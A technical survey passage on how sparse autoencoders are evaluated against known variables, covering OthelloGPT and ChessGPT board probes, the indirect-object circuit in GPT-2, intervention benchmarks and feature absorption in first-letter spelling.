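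*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, an eight-layer model with 512 entries in each activation. It was trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It never received the board or the rules as input. The paper probed for the state of the board because that state is a complicated function of the moves but easy for a program to compute. A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, so if it can read the board from an activation, the network must have done most of the computation.

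Linear probes at first had error rates of 20% or more because their labels were "black", "white" and "empty". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, and linear probes were then accurate by the fourth layer. Anyone who searched an SAE for a "black disc on c4" latent before this discovery would probably have blamed the SAE for a fault in the labels.

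Later probes were nearly perfect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes worked even on a one-layer version of the model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy after layer 5. It also reports that a new probe, trained after the first probe's directions were deleted from the activations, was right only 33% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing at random among a square's three possible states. The paper concludes that the network holds only one linear copy of the board. But a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time on ordinary games, so the second probe was badly fitted unless the test data contained the three states in equal numbers.

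### Nine latents for 180 variables

In early 2024, researchers used OthelloGPT to test whether an SAE would find variables they had named in advance. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 yes-or-no variables, such as "d3 holds an enemy disc". They trained their own OthelloGPT and fitted linear probes to its activations after layer 6. The probe directions had an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 variables. The other 12 concerned the four central squares, which hold discs from the start.

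They then trained a ReLU SAE with 1,024 latents on the same activations. It had an L0 of about 122 and explained 83% of the variance. They counted a variable as found if any single latent had an AUROC above 0.9 for it, the same threshold the probes had passed. Nine of the 180 variables met this criterion.

All nine latents tracked whether a square was empty. This is the easiest property to determine, because a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the transcript. The colour of a disc away from the corners depends on all the later flips, and the best latent for it had an AUROC of 0.83.

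This OthelloGPT was weaker than the original. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original, and its probes misclassified 10% of squares. However, a second group had trained SAEs on the original model and said informally that their results were very similar.

The choice of layer and SAE mattered more. The researchers raised their count to 33 by training on earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights. A follow-up experiment on layer 3 found 29 variables with the usual sparsity penalty, 45 with a modified TopK rule and only 1 with no pressure towards sparsity. Sparsity helped latents correspond to squares, but even the best of these SAEs missed three quarters of the variables.

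The matching rule was also strict. Even a latent that never fires falsely must fire on at least 80% of the true cases to reach an AUROC of 0.9, because its AUROC is (1 + r)/2, where r is the share of true cases on which it fires. The researchers found a latent that seemed to fire when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. Its firing would reveal the contents of all five squares, but it would not count as a match for any of them, because each square often holds a white disc when at least one of the others does not.

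### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced one score that ignores such latents and another that counts them. They used two models of the same size, the original OthelloGPT and ChessGPT, which was trained on 16 million human chess games. ChessGPT reads transcripts one character at a time, and 99.8% of its predicted moves are legal.

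For each game they trained more than 500 SAEs, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations after layer 6. They tested the SAEs only when White was about to move, so that "mine" always meant the same colour. Their main variables were the 12 kinds of chess piece on each of 64 squares, 768 in all, and the two colours of Othello disc on each square, 128 in all. They did not score empty squares.

They calculated coverage, the score based on single latents, as follows:

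1. Count a latent as "on" when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest value it ever takes.
2. Compute every latent's F1 score for a variable and keep the best one.
3. Average these best scores over all the variables, and repeat with other fractions to find the highest average.

Board reconstruction combines many latents:

1. On 1,000 games, find every variable that is true at least 95% of the time when a given latent is on. The latent may now vote for those variables.
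2. On 1,000 different games, predict that a variable is true whenever at least one of its voters is on.
3. Compare each predicted board with the real one using F1, and average over boards.

One chess latent shows why a latent may need to be interpreted at several activation thresholds. When it fired at all, a white knight stood on f3 98% of the time. When it fired at more than half its maximum strength, a black bishop also stood on g4 98% of the time.

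The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never on any other position. The best single latent has an F1 of only 0.18, but together the ten detect all of these positions and score 1.

| Best score | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
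| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

These are the best results from a large collection of SAEs, so someone who trains just one should expect lower scores. An appendix to the same paper gives lower best scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The order is unchanged, but by those scores the SAEs fall much further short of the probes.

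### Scores that need no knowledge of the board

A network with random weights has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on the characters it receives. An SAE trained on those activations can therefore capture any variable that follows from simple patterns in the transcript. Such SAEs have a reconstruction score of only 0.01, so the score of 0.85 for SAEs trained on ChessGPT depends almost entirely on what ChessGPT learned.

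Karvonen and colleagues found another shortcut when they tested an SAE on layer 1, where probes detect very little about the board, and it reached a reconstruction score of 0.52. Most pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game, and the network has access to the position in the transcript, which indicates how early it is. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares from the scoring, the layer-1 SAE's score fell to 0.01, while the layer-6 probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. The chess results in the table also exclude these pieces. Shi and colleagues looked for a comparable control in the benchmarks for ordinary language models and found none.

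The paper also tested chess concepts that involve more than one square, for which the random model is an equally useful comparison:

| Variable | Probe, trained model | Best latent, trained model | Best latent, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player to move can still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
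| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The en passant latent is the most impressive, because the SAE learned it without labels and the capture is legal only immediately after a pawn advances two squares to land beside an enemy pawn. The SAE's score for being able to give check is 0.54, barely above the random model's 0.52. Pins are a poor test of the SAE because the probe fails on them too, so ChessGPT may not represent them linearly at all.

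Even the perfect score for check is somewhat suspect, because the transcripts mark a checking move with a plus sign and the latent may only be tracking that recent character. The comparison with the random model did not reveal this shortcut, perhaps because the random model's layers do not carry the plus sign forward in a form that a probe can read.

### Missed information or combined squares?

Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that SAEs miss some of what the network represents. The researchers who found 9 of 180 variables also suggested that SAEs may miss most of a model's interesting features. Their critics replied that an SAE may contain the information in another form, because its loss favours latents for combinations of squares.

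Suppose two discs each add a vector of length 1 to the activation, at right angles to each other. An SAE with one latent per disc needs two active latents, and the penalty on their values is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points midway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers both the penalty and the number of active latents (L0) without making the reconstruction less accurate. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the general problem with the example of an SAE that learns a "red triangle" latent in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", which can happen even if the model treats colour and shape independently.

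Halfway through an Othello game there are more than 30 discs on the board, so an SAE with one latent per disc would need more than 30 active latents just to describe the position. It could use fewer active latents if some of them each represented a combination of discs. An SAE has too few latents to represent every possible combination this way, but some combinations are common enough to justify their own latent.

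The reconstruction scores support the critics on the main point. Latents that can reconstruct the board with an F1 score of 0.85 or 0.95 must hold far more information about it than coverage of about 0.5 suggests. Karvonen and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to latents that detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

The remaining gap in chess, from 0.85 to the probes' 0.98, is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the voting rule. The rule ignores every latent with a precision below 95%, how strongly a latent fires above the threshold, and any information given by a latent not firing. One false vote is also enough to put a piece on the board.

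A linear probe trained on all the latents would help settle this. If it also scored 0.98, the voting rule would be at fault. If it scored much less, adding the residual to the probe's input would show whether the residual contains the missing information. Karvonen and colleagues compared their SAEs only with probes on the original activations, so their results don't settle the question.

A high reconstruction score could also come from latents that recognise popular chess openings. Such a latent would predict the positions of many pieces with high precision, even if it responded only to the familiar sequence of moves. Testing the same latents on games with unusual moves would reveal this, because their precision would drop. Reconstruction was even better for OthelloGPT, whose training games consist of random legal moves and have no popular openings. This is only limited evidence against the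 explanation, because the rules of Othello themselves produce long lines of one colour.

It is also unclear whether the network itself represents the conjunctions or only the SAE does. When experimenters edit OthelloGPT's activations along the probe direction for one square, its predictions change to moves that are legal on the edited board, so the network uses something close to single squares. But whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of discs, so later layers may well compute combinations too. One researcher who trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT found more single-square latents in the middle layers and more combinations near the end, which fits the higher count that the 2024 researchers obtained from earlier layers.

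### Why perfect coverage may be out of reach

If the network does store some configurations as single features, an accurate SAE should have latents for them. Those latents would track individual squares poorly, so coverage would fall below 1 even though the SAE was accurate. Nobody knows how many such features the networks have, so the best possible score is also unknown.

The way coverage is calculated can also lower the maximum possible score. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the published evaluation code leaves out empty squares in Othello but still divides by all 192 variables. Only 128 can contribute, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. They kept this convention to make their scores comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues. If the original 0.52 was calculated the same way, the average over the 128 variables was 0.78, a much smaller shortfall.

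The random model's score is consistent with this. Over a whole game, each colour holds about a quarter of the squares. A latent that was always on would therefore have a precision of about 0.25 and a recall of 1 on a typical variable, for an F1 of 0.4. Two thirds of 0.4 is 0.27, which matches the coverage reported for the random Othello model. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that an Othello coverage score of about 0.27 requires no information about the board.

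Chess may have a milder version of the problem. Of the 768 variables, 32 describe pawns on the first or last rank, where pawns never stand. The evaluation leaves out another 32, which describe pieces on their starting squares. If the average counts these 64 variables as zeros, it cannot exceed about 0.92.

### What later designs changed

Karvonen and colleagues developed their scores partly to compare training methods. In their method, p-annealing, the sparsity penalty gradually changes during training from the sum of the latents' values towards a count of active latents. SAEs trained this way had better coverage than those trained with the ordinary penalty, and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. SAEs with 8,192 latents also scored higher than those with 4,096 on both board scores, although the two sizes looked equally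 good on L0 and on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction.

*Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, chose its SAE settings by how well the best latents tracked 93 labelled board concepts, because reconstruction error alone did not show whether an SAE had captured chess structure. Scores on those concepts are therefore not an independent test of the chosen SAEs. The study used a separate set of labels for its main experiments.

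On ChessGPT, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did not significantly improve coverage or reconstruction over ReLU, p-annealed, Gated or TopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs reduce feature absorption in language models, and their early latents must stay general, which might have helped with the problem of conjunctions. Above an L0 of about 150, they did slightly worse than the other SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 active latents is already a lot for an activation with only 512 entries, and they give more weight to their results on a larger language model.

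Cao and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared eight designs on OthelloGPT at an L0 of roughly 220. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, while a linear probe on the same layer classified 99.4% of squares correctly. They picked each SAE for its sparsity, so the low scores don't show each design's best performance. Across their wider search, coverage still peaked near 0.5 out of a possible 0.667, about the same as in 2024.

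Their main experiment tested whether a detector could identify illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the network's internal state shifts from one move to the next. Illegal moves tend to produce smaller shifts than usual. The detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE. A linear probe trained with labels reached 0.94 on the activations. The SAE made illegal moves easier to detect without labels, but the detector still missed much of the information that the probe used.

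Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, changed the chess model itself to try to make its neurons easier to interpret. Their model sends each token to two of eight small subnetworks, in which few neurons are active at once. Without an SAE, its neurons reached a coverage of 0.43 and a reconstruction score of 0.84, compared with 0.36 and 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted moves about equally well. In a separate test, giving an ordinary model 8,192 neurons per layer raised coverage to 0.53, while an SAE with 4,096 latents on a narrower model reached 0.45. On these scores, the neurons of a suitably built network can match the latents of an SAE, though this SAE was only one baseline and probably not the best available.

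## Names and positions in a sentence whose circuit is known

A program can compute what stands on every square of a chess board, but its output doesn't show whether the network itself uses the contents of individual squares in its computation. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reduced this doubt by choosing a task for which earlier researchers had already traced the variables the network uses.

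### The task and its circuit

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, in this case "Mary". On Makelov and colleagues' test sentences, GPT-2 small predicts the right name about 91% of the time, and it assigns a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject in about 99% of cases.

Three variables describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and which of the two names comes first. The experimenters can change any one without changing the other two.

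In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Researchers call such a group of cooperating components a circuit. In simplified form, it has three stages:

1. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated name and pass on its identity and position.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from the repeated name.
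3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The real circuit also contains backup heads, which can take over when a name mover fails. Makelov and colleagues therefore edited whole groups of heads at once, which gave them a stronger effect to measure.

### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary that uses the labels directly, with one entry for each value of each variable. The entry for Mary as indirect object is a difference between two averages:

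u(object = Mary) = average x when Mary is the indirect object − average x over all sentences

The other two variables vary independently of this one, so their effects average out. The dictionary then approximates the activation for the example sentence with three entries:

x ≈ average x + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = object first)

To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, the experimenters subtracted Mary's entry and added Alice's. They compared each edit with a counterfactual patch. For the patch, they ran GPT-2 on the same sentence with Alice in Mary's place, copied the resulting activations into the original run, and recorded the predicted word. An edit counted as accurate if it led to the same prediction. Swapping one entry matched the patch more than 80% of the time for every variable and every group of heads tested.

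This sets an upper bound for the SAE tests. If swapping labelled entries works, the heads carry the variable and later parts of the network use it, so the network can't be the reason an SAE fails at the same place. The entries also use the same information as a linear probe. With unlimited data, all of a variable's entries are zero exactly when the best linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

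An SAE could in principle beat this ceiling, because a latent's activation can vary in strength while each labelled entry has a fixed strength. The choice of variables also matters, since a dictionary with entries for the first, second and third name in the sentence approximated the network's behaviour poorly. But the original three variables are not the only good description, because a dictionary with a separate entry for each combination of name and order gave almost the same reconstructions.

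### Is the reconstruction enough?

Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs on sentences of this one form and general SAEs on ordinary web text. Both were ReLU SAEs. The task SAEs had 1,024 latents for head activations of 64 numbers, and the general ones had 8,192.

The sufficiency test replaces x with the reconstruction x̂ and measures how far GPT-2 still scores the indirect object above the subject. The necessity test removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation plus the residual. If the residual contains nothing useful for the task, GPT-2 should do as badly as it does with the average activation alone.

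The task SAEs did reasonably well on both tests, though worse than the labelled dictionary, and the general SAEs did notably worse than the task SAEs. At single locations, most task SAEs recovered more than 80% of GPT-2's preference for the right name, measured from the average-activation baseline, with fewer than 25 active latents. The general SAEs probably did worse because they were trained on web text, where sentences of this form are rare.

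The necessity test is a causal version of probing the residual alone and shares its weakness. GPT-2 may be able to use what weakly firing latents leave in the residual, even if those latents have lost no information about the name.

### Editing a few latents

A reconstruction can be accurate even if no small set of latents controls one variable separately. The sparse control test checks for this:

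1. Take two sentences that differ in one variable and encode the activations of both.
2. Search for at most k latents to remove from the original activation or add from the other one, so that the result comes as close as possible to the other activation.
3. Run GPT-2 on the edited activations and compare its prediction with that of the counterfactual patch.

Swapping one latent for another takes two changes (k = 2), the same number as a labelled edit. The search chooses latents separately for each sentence, without using their meanings, so an SAE can pass even if it represents Mary with different latents in different contexts.

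An SAE could pass this test without separating the variables if it had one latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and order. Swapping one latent for another would then replace the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removed. Each latent's share is the projection of its contribution onto the whole reconstruction, scaled so that the shares add up to 1.

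| Dictionary | Training data | Agreement with the counterfactual patch |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled entries | Task sentences | Above 80% with one swap |
| ReLU SAE | Task sentences | Clearly lower, even with 6 changes |
| ReLU SAE with its dictionary frozen at random values | Task sentences | Much lower than for the trained task SAE |
| ReLU SAE | Web text | Often no noticeable effect below 32 changes |
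| Gated and TopK SAEs | Task sentences | Close to the labelled entries with 2 changes, with TopK the closer |

The results for the subject's name were mostly uninformative. Changing that name rarely changes the right answer, so not intervening usually gave the same result as the patch.

The last row of the table comes from the final version by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in which they revised their 2024 conclusion that SAEs fall short of labelled dictionaries. The newer designs nearly closed the gap, but under favourable conditions. The experimenters trained the TopK SAEs only on sentences of this form, and allowed them exactly three active latents because they knew that three variables mattered. Someone auditing a model for an unknown behaviour would have neither advantage.

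A smaller experiment in the same paper tested TopK SAEs with general training, using a small model trained on children's stories. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport. Labelled entries could change the animal while leaving the sport almost unchanged. The new animal then outscored the other animals 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a full patch. TopK SAEs trained on the model's ordinary stories could not match the labelled entries, even with eight latents changed. So the better design probably doesn't remove the disadvantage of general training, though the evidence is indirect because the model and task are different.

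The frozen-random baseline shows that the task SAEs' learned directions gave real control. The general SAEs did no better than the frozen SAE, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned directions, because the frozen SAE's encoder had trained on the task sentences. The general SAEs were also early ones, and between 20% and 90% of their latents almost never fired on any text.

The result was better on an easier task, in which GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping two latents of a ReLU task SAE produced the counterfactual prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. This test used only the years 1701 to 1720 and reduced each prediction to one of two classes.

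### Do latents line up with the variables?

The last test gives each latent the description that best predicts when it fires, as measured by F1. The candidate descriptions include single values (such as "the subject is John"), combinations of a name and a position, and groups of up to 10 names for task SAEs or 30 for general ones.

Many latents had F1 scores above 0.8, even in the general SAEs. One latent on a name mover's output fired when the indirect object was Ashley, with an F1 of 0.95. Another had an F1 of 0.86 for a group of 23 names, most of them beginning with E. On web text, it fired just before words beginning with E, so "names beginning with E" described only part of what it tracked.

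The kinds of latent also matched the known circuit. Duplicate token heads had latents for the repeated name, and name mover outputs had latents for the indirect object. In task SAEs, edits using the latents with the best F1 scores worked almost as well as edits from the unrestricted search. In general SAEs, even the latents with the best F1 scores gave little control unless the experimenters changed many of them.

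Makelov and colleagues also asked whether the well-described latents on the name movers' outputs were complete. They kept these latents at their original values and replaced all the others with values from a sentence with a different indirect object. GPT-2 still predicted the original name, even when they kept only latents with an F1 above 0.8. But when they instead replaced only those latents, the prediction switched to the new name much less reliably.

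Both edits combine well-described latents from one sentence with the other latents from another. The results therefore probably differ because of the parts of GPT-2 outside the edited heads, which are still processing the original sentence. Since those parts help to preserve the original answer, the first result is weak evidence of completeness.

### Hidden names and a split variable

Makelov and colleagues found two distortions in the queries of one name mover head. A head's query determines which tokens it attends to. This head's queries carry all three variables, and removing either name changes GPT-2's preference by about the same amount.

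The SAEs nevertheless learned latents for indirect objects but very few for subjects. At the best settings in a wide search, 85% of names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for their role as indirect object, but only 10% had one for their role as subject. More latents and more data didn't fix this. The labelled entries for indirect objects were slightly longer vectors, so they contributed more to the squared error. When the experimenters artificially shrank these vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for subjects. The experimenters call this effect feature occlusion.

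The subject's name could still be spread over several latents. But the control test for the subject was informative only at these queries, and the ReLU SAEs failed it there.

The other distortion affected the order of the names. This variable has only two values, but the SAEs split it among 10 or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of the sentences that shared one order, and the subsets had no clear meaning. Latents from different training runs and datasets were more similar than expected by chance, so random overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting.

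An artificial example suggests that the loss rewards using more latents than are needed to represent a variable. Suppose that activations form two round clouds in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite points at distance 2 from the origin. Two latents would be enough to identify which cloud an activation belongs to. Yet an SAE with 1,000 randomly chosen latents achieves a lower loss, whatever the sparsity penalty. The random scatter within each cloud has a typical length of 10, five times the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre, so most of the squared error comes from the scatter. Extra latents can reduce that error even if they give no new information about which cloud an activation belongs to.

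### When reading and editing disagree

An SAE can fail a reading test and still pass a causal one. This can happen with the order variable because it is split, so no single latent means "the indirect object comes first", but the search can still find the latents that carry the order in a particular sentence and swap them. It can also happen with silent latents that steer when forced to negative values, as in the artificial data.

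The reverse also happens, as with the strand direction in Boltz-1. One possible cause is that the network uses the variable in a way that cancels the edit, as in the name movers. Their queries and their keys (the vectors that queries are matched against) both carry the subject's name, and the match between them reduces attention to the repeated name. If an experimenter changes the subject's name in both, they still match, so Makelov and colleagues expected little change in the output.

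A latent may also track something that merely accompanies the variable. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, a 2024 study of SAEs on models of artificial languages with known grammars, found latents that matched meaningful properties of the text, but editing them did not have the intended effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the similar point that a latent ranked higher for its statistical association with a task need not have a larger effect when edited.

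Even good latents can give different results in detection and editing because the two tests depend on different positions. Reading the activation at a word helps detect which word the model has written, but an edit that changes the word has to come earlier. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared latents chosen at these two positions. Choosing them before the word made detection worse and improved editing in some models but not in GPT-2.

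### Comparing latents with learned subspaces

The indirect-object experiments cover one small model and a few sentence templates. Some benchmarks for larger models use the same kind of edit. *RAVEL* (2024), for example, tests facts about entities such as cities. An edit should change the chosen attribute (cause) and leave the others alone (isolation), and the score averages the two. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a version for SAEs, in which a learned mask selects the latents to copy from Tokyo's activation into that of Paris. If the mask works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

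*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies such edits to variables in a proposed algorithm. The algorithm carries a one from the units to the tens for 17 + 25, but carries nothing for 30 + 47. If the experimenter copies only the carry value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such edits that produce the expected answer.

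They compared several ways to choose what to copy. A mask can select individual neurons (here, single entries of the activation) or SAE latents. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses labels to learn new directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that DAS rotates both activations, swaps the part that lines up with the variable, and rotates back.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported these baselines together with new methods from a competition. The table gives scores at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, in percent:

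| Variable | Whole activation | Selected neurons | Selected SAE latents | DAS | Best new entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 62 | 80 | 72 | 83 | 89 |
| City's country | 53 | 59 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| City's language | 57 | 64 | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Carry in addition | 45 | 58 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| Position of the right answer | 68 | 73 | 65 | 91 | 94 |

DAS has an advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from labels. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is fairer, since a mask trained on the same labels selects from both. The latents did worse than neurons on every variable. On Gemma 2 2B, their scores were within a point of each other for continent, language and the carry, but for country neurons scored 65 and latents 56. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for this purpose.

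Scarce data may explain part of the gap for the position of the right answer. That task has only 110 training examples, and a mask over latents has many more settings to learn than a mask over neurons. This explanation doesn't apply to the facts about cities, which have 100,000 training examples.

These scores don't directly measure how much information the latents have lost. A mask can only include or exclude a whole latent, so it can't separate a city's country from its language if one latent carries both. The residual can also lower the score. The benchmark's framework requires a reversible transformation, which an SAE provides only if its residual is kept, and any part of the variable in the residual keeps its old value and counteracts the edit. Another problem is that SAEs with frozen random weights have scored about as well as trained ones on *RAVEL*, although the frozen dictionary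 did much worse on the indirect-object task.

The competition's two new entries extend DAS with nonlinear functions and beat it by up to 15 points in the table. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn to compute a variable that the model never represents. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one on the city facts, which mildly eases that concern. Neither entry covered the indirect-object task.

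## The first letter of a word, and how general latents lose cases to specific ones

The indirect-object sentences all follow a few templates, and the best results on them came from SAEs trained on those same sentences. Testing general-purpose SAEs on ordinary words requires a variable with a definite value for nearly every word. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose the word's first letter.

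A program can read the first letter from a token's text, so nobody has to judge the labels. The language model receives each token as an index number, so it has to learn during training that the token for "short" begins with S. Given a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, usually names the first letter of a new word correctly, even for long tokens that it can't spell in full. Since the model has to use the letter to answer, experimenters can also test which latents affect the answer.

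Spelling also lets the experimenter know for certain that one feature implies another, because every occurrence of "short" is a word that starts with S. In SynthSAEBench, such relations had to be invented.

### One latent for each letter

Chanin and colleagues took single tokens made of English letters, trained a logistic probe for each letter on 80% of them, and tested on the rest. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were not trained specifically for spelling.

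For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction. One or two latents usually stood out, and choosing with a one-latent probe instead gave nearly the same results. No SAE's latents matched the probes' average F1.

In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words that began with their letter. With a high L0, they caught more of those words but also fired on words that began with other letters. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and the sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters such as Z.

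Chanin and colleagues also used the latents to change the model's answer. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for a random new letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this edit often replaced the letter, but the average results hid how it worked completely on some words and hardly at all on others.

### The word "short"

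A latent that detects a first letter well can still fail on particular words. In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it.

Another latent, number 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 usually would.

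To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured the model's score for the letter S minus its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed only the S direction from latent 1085's dictionary direction and repeated the test. Setting the latent to zero now had no significant effect, so its S component had caused the original drop.

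This is feature absorption, because the "short" latent supplies the S direction on the word "short" in place of latent 6510. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate latent 6510 most strongly would see words starting with S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

### Why a sparse dictionary favours exceptions

A small example shows why training produces such exceptions. Suppose a general feature is present on 20% of tokens and a specific feature on 5%, and the specific feature never appears without the general one. Their directions, g and s, have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has the value 1 when present. We ignore all other features.

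One dictionary has a latent with direction g and another with direction s. A second dictionary keeps g but replaces s with g + s, so that its specific latent can reconstruct both features alone. The last two columns give the values of the general and specific latents:

| Features present | Share of tokens | Activation | Dictionary {g, s} | Dictionary {g, g + s} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
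| General only | 15% | g | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 5% | g + s | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average number of active latents | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second uses a fifth fewer active latents. The second dictionary's general latent fires on only 15 of every 20 tokens that contain the general feature, so its recall falls to 75%, while its precision stays at 100%.

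An ordinary encoder can produce these values. If the general latent's encoder direction is g − s, its value is 1 on g and 1 − 1 = 0 on g + s. The exception is built into the encoder, while the latent's dictionary direction remains exactly g, so a test that compared only dictionary directions with true features would give this latent a perfect score.

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach the second dictionary gradually. Let the specific latent's direction be s + δg, and let the general latent read along g − δs. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the average sum of latent values falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20, so each small step towards absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Many SAEs require dictionary directions to have length 1. In those SAEs, the specific latent's final value is √2 instead of 1, and the sum falls less, to about 0.22.

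Shi and colleagues point out that this proof compares only dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't establish that the best dictionary overall uses absorption. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general result for an SAE with a sparsity penalty and an ideal encoder. If one latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another does, the two must have the same direction.

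His example is a "labrador" latent that fires only when a "dog" latent does. Let c be the cosine between their directions. If we tilt the labrador direction towards dog by a small amount ε, we can lower the dog latent's value by ε on labradors without changing the reconstruction. Rescaling the tilted direction to length 1 raises the labrador latent's value by about εc, so the sum of the two values falls by about ε(1 − c), which is positive whenever c is below 1. This requires the dog latent to be active on every labrador, because a latent already at zero can't go lower.

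Dorrell checked a version of this condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, he found no pair among 3,700 latents that violated it, but he found violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, often because one latent fired only when another did. So the relations between an SAE's latents can change on text unlike its training data.

Absorption can occur even when the features' directions don't overlap. In one test, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent for the first feature stopped firing when both were present.

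Real features probably vary in strength, which makes the exceptions less clear-cut. When the general feature's value varied in the same experiment, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific one. With both features at 1.00, the general latent's value was 0.22, but when the general feature fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire. The specific latent carries a fixed proportion of the general direction, and the general latent makes up any shortfall. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. In that case, the general latent's value was 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was alone.

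### Is the letter lost?

In the numerical example, the SAE loses no information about the general feature. The feature is present exactly when at least one of the two latents fires, and a linear probe could detect it by adding their values. The general latent alone provides 0.45 of the 0.72 bits of information about whether the feature is present, and the two latents together provide all 0.72.

This SAE is therefore complete when measured by a probe on all its latents. It falls short only in coverage, because the best single latent has an F1 of 0.86.

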